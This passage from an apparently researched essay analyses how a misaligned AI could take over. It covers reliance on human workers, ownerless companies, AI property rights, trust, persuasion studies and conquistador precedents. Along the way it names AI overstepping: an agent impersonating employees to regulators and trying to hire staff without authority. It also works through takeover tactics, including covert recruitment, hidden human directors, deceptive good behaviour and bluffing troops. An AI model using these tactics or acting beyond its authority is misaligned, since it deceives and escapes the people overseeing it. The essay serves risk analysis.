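Lee also doubts that automating fabs would be as profitable as Cotra expects. Chipmakers have presumably automated most of the routine work already, and keep people partly to fix machines when something unusual goes wrong. Cotra replies that TSMC can't expand fast enough to meet demand, which gives companies a strong reason to automate whatever slows the building and staffing of new fabs. The shortages that ASML and TSMC reported in October support Cotra's claim that demand is strong, but leave open whether robots could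 help meet it.

### How many people an AI would still need

Replacing most workers, even if not all, could greatly strengthen a misaligned AI's position. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. If that number fell to a few thousand, a misaligned AI might be able to coerce the people it needed or find enough volunteers.

The workers wouldn't all need to be experts. Cotra describes people with cameras on their heads and earpieces through which an AI tells them what to do. Even Lee, who expects self-sufficiency to take about 50 years, hopes people wouldn't put up with such a society but thinks it could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. That means humans' tacit knowledge might stop protecting them much earlier than their physical labour does.

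But Lee rejects the idea that a few thousand people would be enough, and thinks an AI running a society by instructing people through earpieces would need tens of millions of workers. A robot might do 99% of a job, but someone has to be there for the other 1%. If an essential material comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. Other jobs are in forests, up telephone poles and in crawl spaces, so an AI couldn't gather all its workers in one place.

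This geographical spread would make coercion harder, because guarding 5,000 people at one site is much easier than controlling five people at each of 1,000 sites in dozens of countries. But people at scattered sites might not know what they were contributing to, and a miner who receives normal wages and orders has no particular reason to refuse.

Nobody seems to have made a good count of the people AI systems depend on. Cotra would like researchers to map the whole AI supply chain, record which tasks humans and robots do at each step, and track how many people the AI systems could lose without being affected. Cotra and Lee would both also watch the number, cost and repairability of humanoid robots. Lee thinks humanoids are an especially good warning sign, because specialised robots usually leave some work for a person nearby.

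### Could AI cause human extinction?

In 2025, three researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, published a study of whether AI could kill everyone. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They examined whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, not whether it would want to.

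They judged that nuclear war would be catastrophic but would most likely leave survivors, because people are so numerous and widely spread. They considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, although an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. They thought ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, but deliberate changes to the atmosphere could, if an AI could carry out a huge industrial programme without being stopped.

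The team concluded that extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about but not impossible, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need all four of the following:

1. The objective of causing extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat.
3. The ability to persuade humans to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. The ability to keep going without human support, since it would have to continue after society began to collapse.

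The last three concern much the same resources a takeover might require. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident, but opposes shutting down AI development because people value its benefits.

The study covers only three kinds of threat, and a capable AI might think of another. Even for those three, its conclusion applies to extinction, not takeover. Someone who wants to rule a country rarely needs to kill all its inhabitants. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the Dutch population of about nine million, and the Netherlands surrendered almost at once. The bombing wasn't the only cause, since the German army had already been fighting in the country for four days, but the Dutch gave up because they saw no point in further resistance.

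An AI could similarly gain control long before it could cause extinction, and would then have much more time to acquire whatever it still lacked. RAND's fourth requirement is therefore a barrier to extinction but may not prevent an AI from taking control.

### Whether an AI would destroy its own support

AI Impacts argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself too. Power stations would soon stop without their operators, and nobody would make replacement parts or new chips. Much of the knowledge needed to restart production would be lost with the engineers.

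A capable enough AI might work out how to do all this itself. But it couldn't be confident of success without practice, and a mistake could end all its plans. Practising would mean running fabs and maintaining power grids, which AI Impacts thinks would be much easier for people to notice than a hidden goal. Such practice may stand out less as companies automate. If a fab's owner had an AI run it to make chips more cheaply, the AI would get the practice it needed with the owner's approval.

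The argument also assumes that the AI cares about the distant future. An AI with no long-term goals might not mind destroying itself, though it would also have less reason to seek power.

One commenter objected that the article exaggerates the AI's difficulties by not looking for solutions as the AI would. Stockpiles are an obvious example. Suppose an AI begins with 10 million chips that fail at random after an average of six years. The number left after t years is:

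chips left = 10,000,000 × e^(−t/6)

After 30 years, about 67,000 chips would still work, enough to run roughly 500 copies of a very large model at 128 chips per copy. These would use perhaps 100 megawatts of electricity, a tiny fraction of what a country uses. The AI would therefore not have to rebuild the chip industry immediately or keep an entire national grid running. It would still need enough robots to maintain a small power supply from the first day, and the abandoned fabs and mines would decay while it learned to use them.

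An AI that wanted to survive would probably find it safer to wait to take power until it had replaced the people it depended on. It might not need to, because, as Cotra points out, AI systems could plausibly control the world while still relying on humans for important physical work. While the AI relied on them, these workers would have some bargaining power, since a strike by grid engineers or fab technicians could hurt it badly. The AI might also end this dependence by inventing a radically different technology.

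That bargaining power might not last. Ferguson describes the historian Matthew Lowenstein's comparison of humans to horses, which flourished while people needed them. The number of horses on US farms peaked at roughly 20 million between 1910 and 1920, then fell to 1.6 million by 1974 as machines took over their work. Lowenstein expects powerful AI to replace humans in less than a decade, whereas replacing horses took centuries. The comparison is imperfect because people, unlike horses, can still decide how many fabs, power stations and repair jobs to hand over to machines.

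## Money, property and legal standing

As long as people run the mines, fabs and power stations, an AI with money can buy what those facilities produce. A deal that lasts longer than a single payment also requires someone who can sign a contract and go to court if the other side breaks it. People and companies usually have both money and this legal standing, but an AI can already hold money in practice without courts treating it as an owner.

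### Holding money without owning it

To spend from a cryptocurrency wallet, you only need its private key, a long secret number. The network checks nothing else, so a program can use the key as easily as a person can. Banks do check identity, and the models in UK AISI's RepliBench tests failed a simulated version of that check. But an agent can spend from an account that a customer has already opened. Monitor's *Umetna inteligenca je prvič sama naročila in plačala pico brez bančne kartice* (2026) describes a British trial in which an AI agent suggested a pizza order and, once the customers approved it, paid Papa John's straight from a bank account.

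The difference between control and ownership becomes clear when someone breaks a deal. Suppose an AI pays $1 million in cryptocurrency for a warehouse, and the seller keeps both the money and the warehouse. The AI could not sue as a human buyer could, because it has no standing in court.

Being unable to sue matters more for some purchases than for others. An AI that rents chips and pays by the hour can lose only an hour's rent to a dishonest provider. A chip plant takes years of deposits, permits and staged payments, and a buyer who can't sue is at risk throughout. The AI could ask a third party to hold the money until delivery, or deal only with sellers who worry about their reputations, but such firms generally want to know who their customers are.

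Theft gets around some of these limits. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). Binance's investigation, which Futurism reported in November, described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the only new element was this tool, which was Binance's own, and that the other steps needed no AI.

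The stolen $6.3 billion would rent a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips for roughly two to three years. A thief would probably have less to spend. If exchanges froze half the money and launderers kept a fifth of the rest, about $2.5 billion would remain, enough for 9 to 15 months. The thief would also need a data centre owner willing to accept a customer whose money the FBI was tracing.

The hackers could take the coins because whoever has the key controls them. They couldn't have taken a warehouse that way, because the land registry would still list the old owner and a forged deed normally transfers nothing. The coins still legally belong to Binance or its customers, so a court can order anyone who receives them to return them. An AI might therefore steal a fortune, but it would need someone whom registries and courts recognise to turn it into secure property.

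### What money can't readily buy

Even people with full legal rights often struggle to turn money into results. Rudolf Laine, who writes about the economics of AI, gives the example of two rocket companies. Jeff Bezos founded Blue Origin in 2000, when he had $4.7 billion, and Elon Musk founded SpaceX two years later. Blue Origin has been much better funded for most of its history and employs almost as many people (about 11,000, compared with 13,000), yet SpaceX has far outperformed it. SpaceX reached orbit in 2008 and Blue Origin in January 2025.

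Laine attributes the difference to talent. Exceptional engineers are rare and hard to recognise unless you are one, and they often care more about a mission than about the salary. The comparison covers only one pair of companies, which Laine chose knowing how things had turned out. SpaceX also had early NASA contracts, and its success may have as many small causes as Walmart's. Blue Origin did eventually reach orbit, so if a shortage of talent was the problem, it delayed the company by many years but didn't stop it.

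An AI that did its own skilled work would mostly escape this limit. A star human engineer can work for only one company at a time, but anyone with enough chips can run a thousand copies of an equally good AI engineer. The copies don't need persuading to join, and small models are cheap to run. Laine therefore expects money to buy results more easily than ever once AI can replace human labour.

If a misaligned AI and its human opponents could all run copies of equally good AI engineers, talent would give nobody an edge, and whoever had the most money, chips and factories would be ahead. Humans' existing wealth would then protect them better than it does now, provided their own AI systems were as capable as the misaligned one and followed instructions. Extra copies also wouldn't provide a launch licence, planning permission, or a technician with ten years' experience of a particular machine.

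### AI agents that run businesses

An AI could also earn money. In 2025, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs began testing whether an AI could make a profit from a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic describes the first shop as a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. A version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock and set the prices.

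The first attempt lost money, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), partly because employees talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss. For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a stock list that showed what it had paid for each item. Anthropic also told Claudius to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. The business added machines in New York and London, and it rarely had a losing week.

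Claudius remained easy to fool. Anthropic gave it an AI manager, which cut discounts by about 80% but approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents were ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a later date for a price fixed in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. It also had no access to a payment interface, so a human had to approve its purchases.

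Andon Labs has since put AI managers in charge of larger businesses. At its San Francisco store, an agent called Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but someone first had to remind Luna of the policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). A visitor in September found no customers in the store, which was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Wall Street Journal reporters had manipulated an earlier AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock, according to the same page.

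In April 2026, the company opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an AI agent that runs on Google's Gemini. PBS's *The barista is human* reports that people make and serve the coffee while Mona oversees almost everything else. Mona began with $21,000, according to Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026). By mid-May it had spent more than $16,000 and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink.

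Mona, the AI that Andon Labs used to start a café in Stockholm, set up the business well. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised jobs on LinkedIn, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It was much worse at daily ordering, and bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where the staff thought they would explode. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the ordering problems on Mona's limited memory, because it forgot old orders once they dropped out of the text the model could see.

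In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café had fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and that on many days running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in. This makes it seem less likely that the café's losses came from one-off setup costs, as Andon Labs had hoped in May.

None of these agents had legal standing of its own. Andon Labs signed the café's lease, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* adds that the café's website names a company, Vectorview AB, as its operator. Mona opened the wholesale accounts, but the company is presumably liable for them. PYMNTS also reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, a small case of an AI using people's standing without their permission.

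These trials are decent evidence that the agents of 2025 and 2026 were bad at running shops, but weak evidence that AI can't make money. Cafés are a hard business for people too, and an AI that needed money quickly would be more likely to sell software, trade or commit fraud. A café would be of little use to it anyway, because at the café's early rate of sales it would take more than 40 years to bring in $3 million, the low estimate for a year's rent on the 128 chips that one very large model needs.

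### Companies with no people in them

If an AI needs a company to sign for it, it might try to control one that has no human owners. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that US law already allows this. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, uses the limited liability company, or LLC, a common type of business that can write most of its own internal rules. The method has four steps:

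1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member, which is the legal term for an owner.
2. The founder gives the company an operating agreement that commits it to do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software and any machinery it uses to the company.
4. The founder leaves, and the company carries on without members.

The software could then buy land or make contracts through the company. It would have to know how to hire a lawyer, since a company that ignores a lawsuit usually loses it. Regulators could still forbid some of the company's activities, and the state could ask a court to dissolve it.

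Another lawyer, Matthew Scherer, thinks courts would reject the fourth step. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so in Scherer's view a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC. Bayern replies that the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute describes cases in which a company survives without members. But New York sets a default time limit for finding a new member, so Bayern's reply shows fairly clearly that a company can exist without members for a while, but less clearly that it can do so indefinitely.

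Bayern also describes methods that don't need a company with no members. A founder could create two LLCs, make each one a member of the other, and leave both. Or a company could have 1,000 members, mostly strangers to one another, and require 990 of them to agree to any change. If the founder paid 20 of them to promise to vote no, at most 980 could agree, and the members would have no practical power. A court can dissolve a deadlocked company if a member sues, but courts rarely do so.

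Only one US state would have to accept any of these methods, because states normally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed. Bayern's reading of the statutes is plausible, but it is still a prediction about how judges would rule in a real case. The need for a founder matters more for takeover, because each method begins with a person or an existing company whose help the AI needs, though only once.

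### LoPucki's warning

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepts that Bayern's method works and finds it alarming. An algorithm could use a company to own property, hire lawyers and spend money on political campaigns. It could also set up more companies and put other algorithms in charge of them. The company would give it an identity, so people dealing with it might not know that no human was in control.

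LoPucki expects such companies to do best at crime, because their advantage over human-run companies is greatest there, and prison doesn't deter something with no body. LoPucki also doubts that governments could stop them. American states compete to attract companies by making few demands, and most will register one without finding out who controls it. If one state became stricter, a company could move to another. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required many companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted those formed in the United States.

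One objection is that an anonymous company is useful to any criminal, human or not, so the algorithm adds less than LoPucki suggests. Another, from Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, is that existing technical and commercial systems already restrict what AI agents can do. For example, a payment company can block a suspicious transfer, whoever ordered it. A system far more capable than the champion Go programs of eight years ago can't make money from a café, though LoPucki reported a common belief at the time that algorithms as sophisticated as those programs could run profitable businesses.

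These objections make the danger look less immediate, but they don't remove it. Payment companies look for suspicious behaviour, which a patient AI could avoid by running an honest business for years. Its company would then have a credit history and long-standing suppliers, which Dierickx and Cool would call asset stocks. The authorities would find it hard to distinguish these from a normal firm's.

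### Companies that humans own and AIs run

Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib think the better response is to bring AI-run companies into the open. In *How to Count AIs*, they propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. AIs would run it, but identifiable humans would have to own it.

Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and an action would legally count as the company's only if it carried that certificate. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AIs. For example, the manager might let one agent spend up to $500 on office supplies but not sell the building. If something went wrong, investigators could trace the action to the company and then to its owners.

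Arbel, Goldstein and Salib don't think it's enough to hold the owners of AI agents responsible. If a Walmart employee murdered people and the law could punish only Walmart, the person best placed to prevent the crime would go unpunished. Owners of AI agents often won't be able to predict or watch everything the agents do. The three therefore propose that an AI that breaks the law through an A-corp should risk losing the money and computing power it needs for its own goals. This would give it a reason to behave even if it cared nothing for the law.

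They also expect A-corps to become more coherent over time. An AI manager that gave broad permissions to agents with different goals would lose resources to them, and its company would eventually fail. The surviving companies would be those whose managers shared the same goals. This would make it easier for a court to punish the right agent, but it could also raise the risk of takeover, because A-corps would reward AI managers for finding allies who shared their goals.

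In reply to LoPucki, the article argues that governments could require A-corps at chokepoints such as access to computing power and US markets, because a company that moved to a more permissive country would still need chips and customers. This is a reasonable answer for companies that want to trade openly, but it does little about an AI that is willing to use stolen chips or a human's company.

Fines would also stop working if the AI became powerful enough. If an AI expects to gain $2 million from a crime and to have a 50% chance of being fined $10 million, its expected loss is $5 million, so the fine deters it. The same fine wouldn't deter an AI that expects to control the courts after the crime, because it would expect to avoid paying.

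### Laws against AI personhood

Idaho ruled out legal standing for AI in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill in March 2026 by 94 votes to 2. Bills in Tennessee, Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri were still pending in June.

Few of the legislators in these states were thinking about AI takeover. Washington's bill followed a local vote to give a river legal rights, and it covers weather and astronomical objects as well as AI. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their software. None of the laws or bills expires or requires a later review. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals' legal rights, is challenging Utah's law, arguing that it breaches the separation of powers. That case was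 also pending in June.

Ohio's bill is the most relevant to takeover because it deals with companies as well as personhood. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, as introduced, would bar an AI from serving as a director, officer or manager, and would void any such appointment. An AI could not own property, including bank accounts and digital assets. Anything it accumulated would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The bill lapses if the legislature doesn't pass it before the 2025–2026 session ends.

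#### Acting through a willing human

None of these measures would clearly prevent an AI from persuading or paying someone to register a company, act as its director and sign whatever the AI writes. The director is a person and the company is a legal entity, so the AI needs no legal status of its own. Directors often take advice, and no law makes it a crime to follow all of an adviser's advice. Ohio's bill would require the owners of risky AI systems to supervise them, but the director could truthfully say they had read and approved every decision.

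The AI would still be in a weak position, because it couldn't sue a director who kept its money. It could spread the risk across many directors. If each of ten directors had a 10% chance of betraying it each year, the chance that all ten stayed loyal for five years would be about 0.5%. But if each held a tenth of the money, the AI could expect to have about 59% of it left. The larger danger is that one director would go to the police and expose the others, so the AI would have good reason to keep them from knowing about each other.

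#### Acting through a shell company

Bayern's methods would be easier to challenge under a law like Ohio's. An operating agreement that hands every decision to software looks a lot like making the software a manager, and a court might well void it. But the court would need a reason to read the agreement, and operating agreements are usually private. Bayern also notes that a founder could lie and name a member who doesn't exist.

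Ohio's bill has a clause on shell companies that would let people harmed by an AI make claims against a parent company that had, for example, deliberately left its subsidiary without enough money to pay them. This is useful when humans hide behind an AI's company, but there may be no parent company to claim against when an AI hides behind a human's company.

Laws that deny AI legal personhood therefore do little to stop an AI that is already concealing itself, but they become more useful once someone discovers it. A developer could use Ohio's rule to claim the assets of its own runaway system without having to prove that each payment was a crime.

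### Property rights as a safety measure

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Salib and Goldstein take nearly the opposite view to these legislatures. They argue that AIs with no rights and humans who can switch them off are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do better if both kept the peace, but each has a reason to attack first, whatever it expects the other to do. They propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. The kind of protection from needless cruelty that some animals have would not be enough, because it wouldn't give the AIs anything to gain from cooperating.

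The argument depends on how much trade is worth over time. If peaceful trade brings an AI a benefit g each year, and δ is its discount factor, the total value of trading forever is:

g / (1 − δ)

With a gain g of 1 per period and a discount factor δ of 0.9, trade is worth 10 to the AI. If a war would bring it a net 6, it does better to keep trading. The rights are necessary because without them humans could take back whatever the AI had earned, and it would have no reason to count on future gains from trade.

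The main objection is that the AI could keep its property after it stopped needing to trade with people. If AI systems and robots learned to do almost everything people do, g might fall to 0.5. Trade would then be worth only 5, and war would be the better choice for the AI. By then, it would also have had years to acquire land, factories and chips legally, so the war would probably be easier to win.

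An AI that benefits from trading with humans could still gain by taking their resources. Economists might point out that trade can benefit both sides even if one of them is better at everything. An AI that is 100 times as good as a human at research and twice as good at gardening gains by doing research and paying the human to garden. But this assumes that the human will be there either way. If the land and energy that support the gardener could instead run machines that produced more, the AI would gain by taking them.

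AIs could also take over peacefully and legally by accumulating wealth. Suppose they own 1% of all wealth and their wealth grows by 20% a year, while everyone else's grows by 3%. They would own half of all wealth after about 30 years.

Denying AIs rights doesn't rule out the same result, because an AI could accumulate wealth through human directors. But if AIs could own property openly, a government could at least see how much they had, and could tax or limit their wealth while it still had the power. Salib and Goldstein's proposal is therefore safest early on, when AIs still gain a lot from people and own very little.

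## Trust, allies and public authority

Trust, alliances and public office depend on what other people are willing to do. This makes them different from chips, which work just as well when stolen, and money, which a thief can spend until someone freezes it. A general, for example, loses the army if all the soldiers go home. A misaligned AI could likewise lose its allies and authority whenever enough people stopped cooperating, no matter how secure its computers were.

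Trust, alliances and public authority are slow to build from nothing. But an AI might not have to build them if people already trusted it, or trusted someone who followed its advice.

### How trust builds up

People judge whom to trust largely from past conduct. Laplace's rule of succession, an old result in probability theory, gives a rough idea of how fast the evidence accumulates. If someone has kept their word in all n of your earlier dealings and you know nothing else about them, the chance that they will keep it next time is:

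(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that a party will be honest in its next dealing at 90% after eight honest dealings and 99% after 98. Each dealing takes time, which is partly why, as Dierickx and Cool argued, companies must earn trust rather than buy it. Under the same rule, one betrayal after 98 honest dealings would lower the estimate only to 98%. In practice people react much more strongly, because a betrayal shows what the other party was prepared to do.

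An AI that answers millions of questions a day could build a long record much faster than any person. But that record is a good guide to its future behavior only if the later dealings are like the earlier ones. A clerk who has been honest with the petty cash for ten years has shown little about what he would do with $50 million and a chance to flee. A misaligned AI waiting for an opportunity to take over would have good reason to behave well in every small matter, so even an excellent record could be nearly worthless as evidence of how it would act when that opportunity came.

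### Currencies, platforms and alliances

Network effects protect institutions that people use because other people use them. Suppose you are choosing between an established messaging service and a new one. Let b be the value to you of having everyone you know on the same service, q how much better the new service is in other ways, and x the share of people who have already moved. You gain by moving if:

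q + bx > b(1 − x), or x > ½ − q/(2b)

If b is 10 and q is 2, the new service becomes the better choice only once 40% of people use it. Until then, it has to attract people who would be better off staying where they are.

Google had plenty of money and good engineers when it launched the social network Google+ in 2011, but it never drew enough people away from Facebook, and it closed the consumer version in 2019. Meta's Threads gained 100 million sign-ups in five days in 2023, largely because people could join with their existing Instagram accounts. Many of them soon stopped using it, but Instagram's network had already helped Meta past the hardest stage, which is attracting the first users.

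The dollar is on one side of nearly nine in ten foreign exchange trades, mainly because traders can rely on others to accept it. If an AI issued its own currency, few people would probably accept it, but the AI could use dollars instead. Similarly, a new military alliance would have trouble competing with NATO, whose 32 members have spent decades training together and promising to defend one another. But an AI that advised one member's government would have some influence over NATO.

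Network effects protect an institution from outside rivals much better than from someone who gains control of it, and they can even help the new controller. If the managers of a payment network began to take orders from a misaligned AI, each customer who wanted to leave would still have to persuade their payees to leave too.

### Why orders need people who obey

The plotters who tried to seize power in the Soviet Union in August 1991 included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB. On paper they commanded nearly all the country's armed force. But the KGB's Alpha unit would not storm the Russian parliament building, parts of the army changed sides, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers were slow to carry out orders, the assembly's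 members voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh describes coups as coordination games. Most officers want above all to avoid being on the losing side or fighting their colleagues, so they support whoever they expect the others to support. Those expectations can shift in a few hours. Plotters try to capture broadcasting stations early because a coup may well succeed if every officer hears that it already has.

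An AI with control of military communications could try to recruit units by telling each one that the others had already joined. The bluff would work only until the units found another way to communicate. An AI that could imitate familiar voices might keep up the deception for longer, but a few people meeting in person would be enough to expose it.

### Inheriting the trust of a billion users

More than a billion people already use AI products. A misaligned AI inside one of these products would already have its users, the company's good reputation, and often access to people's emails and files, so it wouldn't have to build relationships with strangers.

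Some users become strongly attached to a particular model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. GPT-4o didn't need to organise the protest. This was only a small case of customers changing a company's mind about a product, but it shows that users can make it harder for a company to withdraw a model.

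Inherited trust also has limits. Someone who relies on a chatbot for recipes and tax questions may refuse to let it choose how they vote. Much of the trust is also in the product rather than the model. Most people who trust ChatGPT will keep trusting it when OpenAI replaces the model, so a misaligned model could quickly lose all its followers this way.

Secret recruitment is harder than the number of users suggests. Suppose an AI asks people one at a time to do something plainly illegal. Each person agrees with probability p, reports the request with probability q, and otherwise ignores it. The expected number of recruits before the first report is:

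p / q

If 1% of the people a misaligned AI tries to recruit agree and 1% report it, the AI can expect only one recruit before someone raises the alarm, even if it has a billion users to ask. To expect 100 recruits, it would need people to be 100 times as likely to agree as to report it. An AI that knew its users well could improve this ratio by choosing whom to ask. It could also make requests that nobody would think of reporting, such as to collect a parcel or register a company. The risk of being reported therefore limits conspiracies that need knowing accomplices much more than those that need only unwitting helpers.

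### Experiments on AI persuasion

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment testing whether AI could talk people out of conspiracy theories. Each of the 2,190 American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it, then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo. The AI argued against the theory with some participants and discussed an unrelated subject with the rest. Arguing reduced belief by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

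In a 2025 study, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. Excluding ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive than the humans 64% of the time when it had these facts. Without them, it did about as well as the humans.

A much larger 2025 experiment by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that personal details matter less than this. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 models, and tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point to the effect. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and telling it how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked best, although the models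 that did this best also made more false claims. The researchers' most persuasive setup moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed. Among some participants contacted again a month after ordinary conversations with GPT-4o, somewhat more than a third of the effect remained.

People are harder to persuade on subjects they have already thought about a lot. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, the effect on opposition voters was about 10 points.

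These effects are large for a conversation of a few minutes, and the models tested are at least a year behind the best now available. Even the smaller effects could decide a close election if an AI reached enough voters and nobody argued back. However, the participants had agreed to take part and paid attention to what the AI wrote, which voters often don't do. In a real campaign, both sides would also have persuasive AI.

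The experiments measured opinions, but a takeover would also need people to act. Moving someone 16 points on a question about housing policy is very different from getting a soldier to fire on a crowd or an engineer to hand over a password. No ethical experiment could properly test AI's ability to persuade people to do such things, so there is little direct evidence about it.

### Conquest through local allies

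An AI might not need to persuade many people if it could find some who already wanted something it could help them get. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) examines three conquerors who began with very little and relied heavily on such allies.

| Conqueror | What he brought | What he faced | What allies supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico, 1519–1521 | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons | The Aztec empire, with several million people | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors for the final assault, and a refuge after an earlier defeat |
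| Francisco Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 soldiers | The larger Inca empire, during a civil war and an epidemic | The forces of some Inca generals, and puppet rulers |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 Europeans, with ships and some reinforcements from Portugal | Much richer states, some of which had more cannons than he did | Troops in many battles, and garrisons for captured ports |

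Cortés first took the Aztec emperor hostage and tried to rule through him. The people of the capital, Tenochtitlán, rebelled, and the Spaniards fled with heavy losses. They took shelter in Tlaxcala, where the people were already considering rebellion against the Aztecs, and joined them in starting a wider uprising. Cortés returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards, and his allies made up roughly 99% of the army that took the capital.

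Kokotajlo thinks the invaders' technological advantage was too small to explain the result by itself. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. Kokotajlo guesses that the rest of the explanation was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the Spaniards and Portuguese had gained from earlier conquests. They were often good at judging which promises they could break and which outrages people would tolerate.

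In the later talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey you. A conqueror does this partly by winning battles and partly by becoming a better "Schelling point" than the rival rulers. A Schelling point is the option people choose because they expect everyone else to choose it. The conqueror can start with small victories, since each one brings allies for the next. Singh explains coups in much the same way, except that the process takes only a day or two.

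Kokotajlo suggested in the comment on Grace's notes that an AI could advise one side in a war between human factions. Such an AI could gain allies in the same way.

#### What critics dispute

The main dispute is about disease. Matthew Barnett and other commenters objected that smallpox and other diseases from Europe were the main reason the conquerors succeeded. In Peru, an epidemic had killed the emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths led to the civil war. Barnett also pointed out that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late 19th century, although many African societies had no great technological advantage over the Aztecs and Incas. Africans had some immunity to European diseases, and Europeans had little immunity to African ones.

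Kokotajlo first cautioned that such conquests might need a period of chaos, but withdrew the caveat after reading three long history books. He notes that smallpox reached Mexico with the expedition sent to arrest Cortés, that it also killed many of Cortés's allies, and that the Spaniards would have been vastly outnumbered even if it had killed 90% of the Aztecs. Barnett replied that a society that loses 90% of its people loses much more than 90% of its power, because its chain of command also breaks down.

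Albuquerque is the best example for Kokotajlo's argument, since disease did not help him. But he captured ports rather than empires, and he was less successful than Kokotajlo suggests. His attack on Aden failed in 1513, and Portugal did not gain firm control of Hormuz until 1515.

It is also unclear whether the Spaniards were using their local allies or being used by them. Commenters on Kokotajlo's talk cite historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* for the point that Mexico's peoples were already looking for allies against one another. The Tlaxcalans may have seen the Spaniards as a small group of foreigners who could help them defeat an old enemy. After the victory, the Spaniards governed through local nobles and the existing system of tribute, and took a very long time to gain direct control. In Peru, they were putting down rebellions until 1572.

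Three successes are also weak evidence about the odds. In the talk, Kokotajlo estimated that perhaps six to twelve other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He doesn't count these as failed conquests, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the only two of their size in the Americas. But Pizarro and Cortés nearly suffered the same fate.

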